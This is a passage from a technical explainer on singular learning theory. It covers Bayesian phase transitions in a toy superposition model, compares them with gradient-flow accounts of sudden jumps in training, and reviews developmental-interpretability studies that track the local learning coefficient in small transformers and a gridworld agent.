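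Take a region of weights whose best point has loss L. Near that point, a setting keeps most of its probability if its loss exceeds L by less than about 1/n. By the volume formula in the previous section, with ε = 1/n, such settings fill a volume proportional to n^(−λ), where λ is the LLC. The region's total probability is therefore roughly e^(−nL)·n^(−λ). Minus the logarithm of that is the region's free energy:

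F ≈ nL + λ ln n + c

Watanabe proved this formula for large n. The constant c contains the prior's contribution and, in the version that Chen and colleagues use, a slowly growing term that depends on the multiplicity. Regions with lower free energy are more probable, and a free energy difference of 1 between two regions changes their odds by a factor of about 2.7.

The loss term grows in proportion to n, while the complexity term grows only with log n. Going from 100 inputs to 200 adds 100L to the first and 0.69λ to the second. A simple region can therefore have the lower free energy when there are few inputs, despite its higher loss, but with enough inputs the region with the lower loss always has the lower free energy.

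The change of preference is a Bayesian phase transition. If Δ stands for the new region's value minus the old one's, the transition happens at the n that solves

nΔL + Δλ ln n + Δc = 0

### From pentagon to hexagon

For six features and two hidden dimensions, the pentagon has a loss of 0.06874 and an LLC of 7, and the hexagon has a loss of 0.04819 and an LLC of 8.5. So ΔL = −0.02055 and Δλ = 1.5.

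Chen and colleagues calculate the constant from the prior alone, which is a standard normal distribution for each of the 18 parameters. The prior reduces the probability of a setting by the factor e^(−‖w‖²/2), where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared parameters. The hexagon has longer columns and larger biases, so its ‖w‖²/2 is 6.378, compared with 3.624 for the pentagon. The difference, Δc, is 2.7535.

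| Inputs n | nΔL | Δλ ln n | Δc | Sum | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.1 | 6.9 | 2.8 | 7.6 | 2,000 to 1 for the pentagon |
| 300 | −6.2 | 8.6 | 2.8 | 5.1 | 170 to 1 for the pentagon |
| 500 | −10.3 | 9.3 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 6 to 1 for the pentagon |
| 601 | −12.4 | 9.6 | 2.8 | 0.0 | even |
| 700 | −14.4 | 9.8 | 2.8 | −1.8 | 6 to 1 for the hexagon |
| 1,000 | −20.6 | 10.4 | 2.8 | −7.4 | 1,700 to 1 for the hexagon |

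The predicted crossing is at n = 601. Without the constant, it would be at about 445, so the prior matters a good deal at this scale.

### Sampling the posterior

The formula holds for large n, and 600 may not be large enough. To check, Chen and colleagues sampled the posterior directly with the No-U-Turn Sampler (NUTS), an algorithm designed to visit each region of weights in proportion to its probability. They generated ten data sets for each n and ran six chains on each data set from random starting points. Each chain took 500 warm-up steps and then 5,000 more, and they kept the weights from every tenth step after the warm-up, for a total of 3,000 samples per data set.

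They sorted the samples by the number of corners in the outline of the columns and the number of positive biases. To check the sorting, they plotted samples on a map that places similar arrangements close together and inspected samples from each cluster.

The most common arrangement changed from the pentagon to the hexagon between n = 600 and n = 700. In a model with five features, it changed from the square to the pentagon, as predicted. The 4⁺-gon never became the most common arrangement in that model, although its loss is lower than the plain square's. The theory had predicted this too, because the positive bias makes the 4⁺-gon more complex.

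The results are hard to interpret below about n = 400. The posterior is so spread out that many samples don't resemble any polygon, and high-loss squares that the sorting ignores make up a noticeable share of it. Chen and colleagues advise against reading much into any agreement in this range.

The method also fails when n is large. At n = 4,000, most chains started in a 5⁺-gon and rarely left it, so the share of hexagons depended mainly on where the chains started.

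### How much the match at 601 shows

The calculated crossing at 601 agrees closely with the samples, but the calculation leaves out a factor of ½. Chen and colleagues put this factor in front of the squared error when they define the probability of an input, and they say the sampler uses that definition. Including the ½ would halve ΔL and move the crossing to about 1,300, roughly twice the n at which the samples switched.

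The constant also leaves out how steeply the loss rises around each polygon, and it treats the pentagon's three free parameters as completely free, although the left-out feature's column can move only a short way before it disturbs the other features. A rough calculation that treats each valley as a parabola suggests that correcting both would favour the hexagon, by six to eight units of free energy in total. This would lower the predicted crossing to between 100 and 250 inputs, or between 200 and 500 with the factor of ½.

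Chance variation in the data, by contrast, helps the pentagon. At n = 600, the hexagon's total loss is 12 lower on average, but this advantage varies by about 4 between data sets. The pentagon also benefits because the posterior can leave out whichever feature happens to be rare in the data.

The samples at n = 1,000 also suggest that the formula is only approximate. Without the ½, it predicts about two pentagons among 3,000 samples, but in the run that Chen and colleagues inspected, the pentagons formed their own visible cluster. Adding the ½ and keeping the same constant, it predicts mostly pentagons, but hexagons were the most common.

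The close match with 601 is therefore probably partly luck. The experiment is still good evidence for the main idea, because the preferred polygon changed at several hundred inputs, in the direction the theory predicts.

### The Bayesian antecedent hypothesis

Chen and colleagues' Bayesian antecedent hypothesis is that when training moves from one arrangement to another, there is also a Bayesian phase transition between the same two arrangements. The converse need not hold, because a high barrier between two regions may stop training from ever crossing, even though the posterior switches between them.

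The main evidence is that the loss fell and the estimated LLC rose in all the transitions Chen and colleagues saw. If the constants in the free energies were equal, these two changes would guarantee that the free energy curves cross at some n. The constants aren't equal, so they also compared curves that include them. They concluded that six of the eight transitions probably have a Bayesian counterpart and that the evidence for the other two is inconclusive.

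We can estimate all eight crossings by solving the equation with their constants, their tuned LLC estimates for the squares and the exact LLC values for the pentagons:

| Transition in training | Change in LLC | Predicted crossing |
|---|---|---|
| 4⁺⁻⁻⁻ → 4⁻⁻ (inconclusive) | 0.1 | 14 |
| 4⁺⁺⁻⁻⁻ → 4⁺⁻⁻ (inconclusive) | 0.2 | 23 |
| 4⁺⁺⁻⁻ → 4⁺⁻ | 0.8 | 80 |
| 4⁺⁻⁻ → 4⁻ | 0.9 | 90 |
| 4⁺⁺⁻ → 4⁺ | 1.7 | 190 |
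| 4⁺⁻ → 4 | 1.9 | 220 |
| 4⁺ → 5 | 1.2 | 240 |
| 5 → 5⁺ | 1.5 | 1,590 |

Chen and colleagues put the 4⁺ → 5 crossing near 380 because they assume the LLC changes by 2. But their tuned estimate for the 4⁺-gon is 5.8 and the pentagon's exact value is 7, so the change is 1.2.

The order of the crossings also supports the hypothesis. If training follows the same sequence as the posterior, each transition in a run should have a larger critical sample size than the one before. This holds for every sequence here. For example, the critical sample sizes for 4⁺⁺⁻ → 4⁺ → 5 → 5⁺ are 190, 240 and 1,590.

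But the numbers behind this pattern are uncertain. The standard deviations of the LLC estimates for the squares are mostly between 0.4 and 1.5, much larger than the changes in the first two rows. The sampler settings may also have produced part of the ordering (see the previous section).

The posterior experiment doesn't help much with these eight transitions. Six of them involve squares with dead corners, which the sorting didn't track. The crossing for 4⁺ → 5 falls below n = 400, where the samples are unreliable, and the one for 5 → 5⁺ lies above the range of the published comparison. For six features, the experiment clearly confirmed only the switch from 5 to 6, which never happened in training.

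### A possible counterexample

The transition from 4⁺ to 5 could count against the hypothesis. It is also the best-documented transition in training, since it appears in four of the eight plotted runs. The estimated LLC rises, but the number of directions that raise the loss falls from 8 for the 4⁺-gon, if it is a shallow minimum, to 7 for the pentagon.

If the count is right, the pentagon has both a lower loss and a lower LLC. Only the prior then favours the square, and the formula puts the crossing at about four inputs, which is too few for it to be meaningful. The pentagon would be preferable at every realistic sample size, so a Bayesian transition would not explain the jump.

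A more accurate LLC for the 4⁺-gon would help to decide this.

Most of the other transitions have a different problem. The free energy formula assumes that the arrangement has the lowest loss in its region. Squares with both a dead corner and a positive bias are saddles or lie beside one, so settings with lower loss are always nearby. As n grows, the posterior moves towards those settings, and the square's loss and LLC no longer describe the region. The calculated crossing may therefore not correspond to any real switch.

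### Training time is not sample size

A Bayesian transition happens as the learner receives more data. In the training runs, the data set stayed at 1,000 inputs, so the posterior never changed while the weights jumped.

The hypothesis could instead mean that training moves towards arrangements with higher posterior probability given the training data. With 1,000 inputs, seven of the eight transitions in the table lower the free energy. The exception is 5 → 5⁺, where the loss term falls by 6.9 but the complexity term rises by 10.4. At this sample size, the pentagon is about 30 times as probable as the 5⁺-gon under the posterior, so if the transition happened as listed, training moved to the less probable arrangement.

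Training also stopped at configurations with very low posterior probability. One run ended at 4⁻⁻, with only two features represented. By the formula, the free energy there is about 120 units higher than at the hexagon, so the hexagon is about e¹²⁰ times more probable.

Alternatively, n could be the number of inputs processed so far. With batches of 20, training would then pass the predicted crossing for 4⁺ → 5 after about a dozen steps. The actual runs took 225,000 steps, and their plateaus lasted long enough for Chen and colleagues to measure the LLC every 1,500 steps.

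None of this refutes the hypothesis as they state it, which is only that a Bayesian transition exists at some n. They say that the two kinds of transition need not be connected. But we can't use a claim this weak to predict when a jump will happen or where a run will stop. To explain the jumps, the theory would also need a mechanism that links the posterior to the motion of the weights.

### Gradient flow as a rival explanation

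The theory of saddle-to-saddle learning attributes the jumps to slow escape from critical points, a mechanism that doesn't require a posterior. The two-weight model showed a plateau and a sudden drop under the exact average loss, without any data set.

This account also explains the opposing staircases. The loss can only fall under gradient flow, and the LLC tends to rise because each newly learned feature usually fixes the values of more weights. Any process that adds features one at a time would produce the same pattern, so we can't conclude from it that a Bayesian preference is responsible.

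Gradient flow also explains where most of the runs stopped. Left-out features with negative biases usually receive no gradient, so a run can stay at 4⁻⁻ or at the pentagon regardless of the free energies.

The transition from 4⁺ to 5 is harder to explain. If a low barrier surrounds the 4⁺-gon, as the earlier estimate suggested, gradient flow that starts near the 4⁺-gon can't leave. A Bayesian sampler could cross the barrier, because with 1,000 inputs, a barrier of 0.001 in the loss raises the free energy by only about one unit. But the sampler's noise is far stronger than the batch noise in these runs, which seemed too weak to push the model over the barrier. So it isn't clear that either account explains this jump.

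To compare the two explanations directly, we need a stronger version of the Bayesian one, in which training tends to move to the arrangement that the posterior prefers:

| Change to the experiment | If training follows the posterior | If gradient flow is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Use a much larger data set with the same initial weights | The model prefers more complex arrangements | The path barely changes once the data set gives an accurate average gradient |
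| Start closer to a saddle | The preferred arrangement stays the same | The plateau becomes longer, in proportion to the logarithm of one over the distance |
| Train at an ordinary pentagon with well over 601 inputs | The model eventually becomes a hexagon | The model stays a pentagon |
| Assume a narrower prior | The predicted crossings move | Nothing changes, because plain gradient descent has no prior |

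The choice of prior, in the last row, could have a large effect. Halving the prior's standard deviation makes Δc four times as large, which moves the predicted pentagon-to-hexagon switch from 601 to about 1,040 inputs. The training runs would not change. A researcher using the posterior to predict training must therefore justify a particular prior, perhaps from the distribution of the initial weights.

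The third row is the easiest to test. With 1,000 inputs, Chen and colleagues never saw a pentagon become a hexagon, and they suggest this may happen with a low probability per step. But at an ordinary pentagon the left-out feature gets no gradient from any batch, so training longer wouldn't produce a hexagon.

The Bayesian theory predicts which arrangement is most probable for a given amount of data when a learner can explore all of them, and in the posterior experiment that prediction was approximately right. Gradient flow does not explain why a pentagon should be more probable than a hexagon at n = 500.

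### Tests in linear networks

Corlouer and colleagues' work on linear networks favours the gradient-flow account. They note that stochastic gradient descent approximates Bayesian sampling if its noise has the same strength everywhere and in all directions, and the loss has no flat directions. Neural networks violate both conditions. Corlouer and colleagues also cite earlier work in which training got stuck along flat directions of the loss, where a Bayesian learner would not get stuck.

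Researchers have calculated that when the training targets contain random errors, the strength of each learned direction eventually follows a roughly Boltzmann distribution, in which probability falls exponentially as the loss rises. A Bayesian posterior has the same form, but the spread here depends on the learning rate and batch size instead of the number of inputs, and there is no spread if the targets have no random errors.

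Their networks also went through the same stages with and without batch noise, so the stages don't depend on noise that makes training behave like a Bayesian sampler.

This leaves the question open for the toy model. Linear networks of this kind have no poor local minima, so they can't show how training would cross a barrier like the one that may surround the 4⁺-gon. The toy model also can't reconstruct six features perfectly in two dimensions, so some error remains at the pentagon, and the noise in the weights of the represented features doesn't vanish as it does in a linear network that fits its targets exactly.

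### A test in reinforcement learning

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* extends the free energy formula to agents that learn from rewards. Regret, the gap between the best possible expected reward and the agent's own, takes the place of the loss, and n counts the agent's recorded attempts at the task. If we ignore the constants, a switch to a policy with lower regret and a higher LLC happens when

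n / ln n = (increase in LLC) / (decrease in regret)

The paper therefore predicts that training should move in sudden steps from simple policies with high regret to complex ones with low regret. Agents that learned to reach a goal in a small grid followed this pattern. Their regret fell quickly at each transition while the estimated LLC rose, and later stages had higher estimates than earlier ones.

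But in every run the LLC drifted down again during the final stage, although the agent's behaviour hardly changed. A theory in which complexity only rises can't explain this. The free energy formula is consistent with it, because when two policies have equal regret, the simpler one has the lower free energy. Gradient noise might have the same effect without any Bayesian preference. Corlouer and colleagues cite work in which such noise drove networks towards simpler subnetworks.

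The experiments show that the opposing staircases also occur outside the toy model, but they test the antecedent hypothesis only indirectly. They track the LLC during training, and gradient flow would usually produce rising complexity too. A direct test would sample the generalised posterior at different values of n and check for a switch between the same two policies. The paper calls the exact relationship between that posterior and gradient descent an open challenge.

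## From the toy model to developmental interpretability

Nobody can list the critical points of a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, as Chen and colleagues did for the toy model. Researchers can still estimate the LLC throughout training and treat changes in it as signs that something inside the network has changed. Tracking the LLC in this way is the main tool of developmental interpretability, a research programme that took the toy model as one of its two main examples.

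### The programme

Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues (2023) set out the programme in *Towards Developmental Interpretability*, after a meeting of researchers in singular learning theory and AI alignment. They proposed to follow a network through training, find the moments when its structure changes suddenly, and work out what forms at each one. Interpretability research usually analyses a finished network instead. The programme's name comes from developmental biology, which explains an organism by the steps through which it grows.

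The researchers planned to start with known examples of sudden change, including the toy model. At each transition they would save the weights, sort them by whether they took part in the change, and use existing methods to see what had formed. In the best case, developers could one day stop training when an unwanted structure starts to appear.

The plan needs sudden transitions to be common, but not too common. The post lists four ways it could fail:

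- Only a few important structures form suddenly, and the rest build up gradually.
- Transitions happen almost constantly, with no good way to pick out the ones that matter.
- Each transition involves most of the network, so one is as hard to understand as the whole.
- The structures don't fit together into an account of the final network.

The post also conjectures that most sudden changes in training are phase transitions of the Bayesian posterior, and says that the details were "verified by hand" in the toy model. That claim of verification was too strong, because with six features, the only transition the posterior experiment clearly confirmed never happened in training. In a later review, Vanessa Kosoy found the agenda one of the most interesting in alignment, but she pointed to the same gap, that the theory describes ideal Bayesian inference without explaining how it relates to stochastic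 gradient descent.

Later work treats the link between Bayesian learning and ordinary training as an analogy to test. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) describes three steps: treat training as idealised Bayesian learning, use singular learning theory to predict stages, and look for those stages in networks trained the usual way. Finding the predicted stages is only weak evidence for the Bayesian part if gradient flow predicts the same ones.

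In the toy model, researchers can identify the stages of training without the LLC. The loss formula gives the critical points, and researchers can tell from the columns and biases at each plateau which critical point the model is near. The LLC estimate could have stayed flat as the model moved between plateaus, so its rises there are evidence that it tracks the stages. In a larger network, bumps and flat stretches in an LLC curve might reflect real stages or only noise and sampler settings, so each study needs separate evidence that its stages exist.

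### Stages in two small transformers

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained two small transformers in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*. The first learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in ordinary text. It had about 3 million parameters and consisted of two layers of attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones.

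The second model had about 50,000 parameters and learned to do linear regression from examples in its input. Each input contained pairs (x, y), where y was the dot product of x with a hidden vector, plus noise. The hidden vector changed from input to input, so the model had to infer it from the examples.

Hoogland and colleagues estimated the LLC at many points in training, smoothed the curve, and placed a boundary wherever its slope against the logarithm of time was close to zero. This gave five stages for each model:

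| Model and stage | Training steps | Change in loss | Change in LLC estimate | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language 1 | 0 to 900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Learns which token tends to follow which |
| Language 2 | 900 to 6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Learns common longer sequences |
| Language 3 | 6,500 to 8,500 | −0.18 | −1.6 | Some heads start to focus on the previous token |
| Language 4 | 8,500 to 17,000 | −0.40 | +8.6 | Induction heads form |
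| Language 5 | 17,000 to 50,000 | −0.34 | +1.8 | Nothing significant found |
| Regression 1 | 0 to 1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | Learns the best guess that ignores the examples |
| Regression 2 | 1,000 to 40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | Learns to use the examples |
| Regression 3 | 40,000 to 126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | Gets worse on unusually large inputs |
| Regression 4 | 126,000 to 320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | Gets worse on unusually large inputs |
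| Regression 5 | 320,000 to 500,000 | −0.03 | +3.6 | Nothing significant found |

An induction head searches for an earlier copy of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. If a text has already mentioned Ada Lovelace, the head can predict "Lovelace" the next time "Ada" appears.

The last column is based on measurements that don't involve the LLC. Around the end of the first stage, the language model's predictions came closest to the frequencies of token pairs in the text, within 0.3 nats (the unit of its loss) of the best possible score. Deleting the model's information about token positions made almost no difference until the second stage, when it began to make the predictions worse. In the fourth stage, two heads in the second layer started attending to earlier copies of the current token, and the model began to predict much better late in a text than early on.

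These matches make it likely that the boundaries mark real changes in the models. The stages also recurred across five random seeds, although the language model's last stage split further in three of them. But the boundaries depend on the amount of smoothing and on how flat the curve must be to count as a boundary. Hoogland and colleagues also drew the boundaries first and then looked for changes that coincided with them. With enough measurements, something will change near any boundary. A stricter test would fix the measurements in advance and compare the LLC boundaries with randomly placed ones.

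The LLC detects changes that simpler measures miss. In the regression model, Hessian statistics revealed only one of the four boundaries, and the loss curve clearly showed only two.

A stage in the language model is more loosely defined than a transition in the toy model. Each observed toy-model transition that changes the number of features adds one feature. In its first stage, the language model learns the frequencies of a huge number of token pairs. The one-feature equation suggests that it should learn common pairs before rare ones, with no single jump. So we can't assume that the language model passes from one critical point to another at each stage boundary.

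The language model's last stage is a problem for the programme. It takes two thirds of the training steps, and the loss falls almost as much as it does while the induction heads form. Yet Hoogland and colleagues found no significant change in structure. This could be the first failure on the 2023 list, in which learning is gradual.

It could also be the second, with many transitions too small to see. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, cite work by Kangaslahti and colleagues, who found sudden improvements in particular skills that a smooth overall loss had hidden. The improvements appeared only when they split the loss by type of example. Elhage and colleagues suspected that smooth loss curves in larger models also hide sudden changes.

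A single LLC for the whole network also can't show where a change takes place. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) therefore estimate the LLC for one component at a time, varying that component's weights while holding the others fixed. They use this refined LLC to track how the attention heads of a two-layer transformer take on different roles.

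*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) notes that LLC measurements can be repeated automatically for every component, but even when they locate a change, they can't by themselves identify which computation changed.

### An agent whose stages are visible in its behaviour

The reinforcement-learning experiment from the previous section separates the stages from the LLC more cleanly. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, a simulated mouse looks for cheese on a grid of 11 by 11 open cells. There are only 14,520 ways to place the mouse and cheese, so the researchers could calculate exactly how the mouse would act in each arrangement and how far it fell short of the best policy.

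They defined three main phases by behaviour:

1. The mouse moves up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is.
2. It heads for the top-left corner, where the cheese often is, and passes through the cheese if it lies on the way.
3. It takes a shortest path to the cheese.

An agent counted as being in a phase when its action probabilities were close enough to this description. The definition did not use the LLC, and moderate changes to the cut-off barely moved the boundaries.

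Across 25 random seeds, the average LLC estimates for the three phases were 28.4, 126.2 and 328.7, with standard deviations of 5.7, 47 and 85. If the values were roughly normally distributed, a random estimate from one phase would exceed a random one from the previous phase about 98 per cent of the time. The estimates therefore order the phases well, even though their size varies a lot.

The researchers chose the settings for these 25 runs because those settings produced two transitions most often. At some other settings the agents skipped the second phase, sometimes in every run, so the sequence of stages depends on the task as well as the network.

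Agents also took longer to reach the second phase when the reward depended less on speed. A mouse that arrives on step T earns γ^(T−1), where γ is the discount rate. With γ = 0.97, it earns 0.76 for a ten-step path and 0.56 for a twenty-step path. With γ = 0.99, it earns 0.91 and 0.83, so taking the shorter path adds less reward.

Both explanations of the jumps predict this delay, because a smaller gain in reward raises the number of attempts at which the posterior switches and weakens the gradient that leads away from the first phase.

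### Learning to count characters

*The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* (Chaudhari, ICML 2026) studied stages without relying on the LLC. A small transformer learned to predict line breaks in synthetic text with a fixed line width, which requires tracking how many characters are already on the line. The network came to represent this count as a position along a curve in its hidden space. The curve emerged during a sudden change in training, as the network began to predict line breaks accurately.

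Chaudhari then removed the part of the hidden space that held the count. The removal had no effect early in training, but it increased the loss more and more as the curve took shape. This is stronger evidence than two curves bending at the same time, because it shows that the network had come to depend on the structure.

The weights also behaved as they would when leaving a saddle point. The attention weights changed along only a few directions, the loss temporarily curved downwards in one direction, and smaller initial weights delayed the transition. The one-feature equation also predicts a delay, although the delay may follow a different law in a transformer because it has more layers.

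Downward curvature alone would be weak evidence, because a way down from a saddle doesn't guarantee that training reaches the solution we expect. In *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking*, Xu (2026) trained small transformers on several kinds of modular arithmetic at once. Such networks often memorise their training examples first and learn the general rule much later, a pattern called grokking. The networks trained without weight decay never learned the general rules, even though they had nearly as much downward curvature as those trained with the strongest decay.

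Xu also reports a consistent learning order: multiplication, then sums of squares, then addition. This order holds for all three seeds at the strongest weight decay. At the weakest, the model learned sums of squares last with two seeds and first with one.

### Stages in which the LLC falls

In the toy model, the loss fell and the LLC estimate rose at every observed transition. The larger systems don't always follow this pattern. The estimate fell during one stage of the language model's training and two stages of the regression model's, and it drifted down in the gridworld agents after they had learned to go straight to the cheese.

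The language model's fall is small, at 1.6, but the stage appeared in all five seeds. The regression model's second fall, of 44.1, is too large to be sampling noise, because repeated estimates for that model had a standard deviation of about 4.

Hoogland and colleagues suggest a partial explanation for the regression model. Many of the weights that scale its final hidden values shrink to zero during these stages. Once a hidden value is multiplied by zero, the weights applied to it afterward can vary freely without affecting the output. If each freed direction lowered the LLC by ½, as in the toy model, a fall of 44 would correspond to about 88 directions. This freedom resembles that of a left-out feature at the pentagon, though in the regression model the loss keeps improving slightly.

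As Hoogland and colleagues say, existing theories of network development don't account for such falls. In deep linear networks, saddle-to-saddle learning produces increasingly complex solutions. The free energy formula favours a simpler solution with equal or lower loss, but apart from the effect of the constants, it does so for any amount of data. So the formula gives no critical sample size and can't predict when the fall should happen.

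Even in the toy model, the estimate rose from the 4⁺-gon to the pentagon, although counting directions suggested it would fall. Until someone resolves that disagreement in a model with 18 parameters, we should be careful about interpreting smaller changes in models with thousands or millions of parameters.

### What the larger models don't have

Plateaus or stages with different LLC estimates also appeared in the transformers and the gridworld agents, but the mathematics behind them in the toy model didn't carry over. Without a list of critical points, researchers can't say which one a transformer is near, or whether it is near any. Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that their checkpoints usually aren't the local minima that the LLC requires. They still found stable estimates, and they call explaining this stability an open problem.

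The larger models also have no exact coefficients to compare the estimates with. The language model's LLC could be as high as half its parameter count, about 1.5 million, but its estimate rose by only 58 during training. The model may have an enormous number of free directions, or the sampler may miss most of the directions that aren't free. Nobody can count the free directions, so we can't distinguish these explanations.

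The estimates are also in doubt because the sampler reaches weights far worse than the models being compared, as it did in the toy model. For the language model, the estimate is about 21.7 times the average excess loss of the sampled weights. The estimate rose by 48.9 over the first two stages, so the excess loss grew by about 2.3 nats, several times the 0.4 nats by which the model improved while its induction heads formed. It's safer to read the estimates as an index of how sensitive the network is to disturbance than as a count of directions.

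The LLC studies are also not fully independent of one another, because Daniel Murfet is an author of the toy-model paper, the 2023 programme, both transformer studies and the gridworld study. Replications by other groups, with their own sampler settings, would add more evidence than a study of another system by the same researchers.

These LLC results are not yet forecasts. Biderman and colleagues make prediction the first test of a science of training, while a review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), treats forecasting a model's behaviour as the aim of a separate line of research. Hoogland and colleagues estimated the LLC from saved checkpoints, which took around 200 hours on a graphics processor for the 3-million-parameter model. In the discussion of *Towards Developmental Interpretability*, Murfet said that the learning coefficient seemed to signal transitions in the toy model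 before the loss did. The published toy-model curves can't confirm this because smoothing obscures which changed first.

### Whether anyone has watched superposition form

None of these results shows superposition forming in a larger model. To observe it, researchers would have to know the features, show that there are more of them than dimensions, and measure how their directions come to overlap. The language-model study tracks attention heads and token statistics, and the gridworld study tracks behaviour. Xu uses the term "superposition subspace" for the directions in which the weights move during training, not for overlapping features.

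The regression model comes a little closer. Towards the end of its second stage, the vectors for its inputs and their positions collapse into fewer dimensions, and later it reads its answer from only a few of them. The collapse could force features to overlap by fitting the same information into less space, or it could mean that the model had been using more dimensions than it needed.

The character-counting transformer comes closest, because a geometric arrangement forms during training and the network starts to depend on it. If we treat each possible count as a feature, exactly one feature is active at any point in the text, as in the high-sparsity limit, and a curve can represent many counts in few dimensions.

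But counts have an order, unlike features in the toy model. Confusing 41 characters with 42 matters much less than confusing 1 with 42, so it makes sense for neighbouring counts to have similar directions. In the toy model, positive overlap between two features only increases the loss. Chaudhari describes a single ordered quantity, not separate features competing for dimensions.

A more direct experiment would train a small transformer on synthetic text with more known, unordered features than hidden dimensions. One group of researchers could record the features' directions at every checkpoint and mark when they jump, while another group placed stage boundaries using only the LLC. Comparing the jumps with the boundaries would show whether the LLC can be used to detect superposition as it forms.
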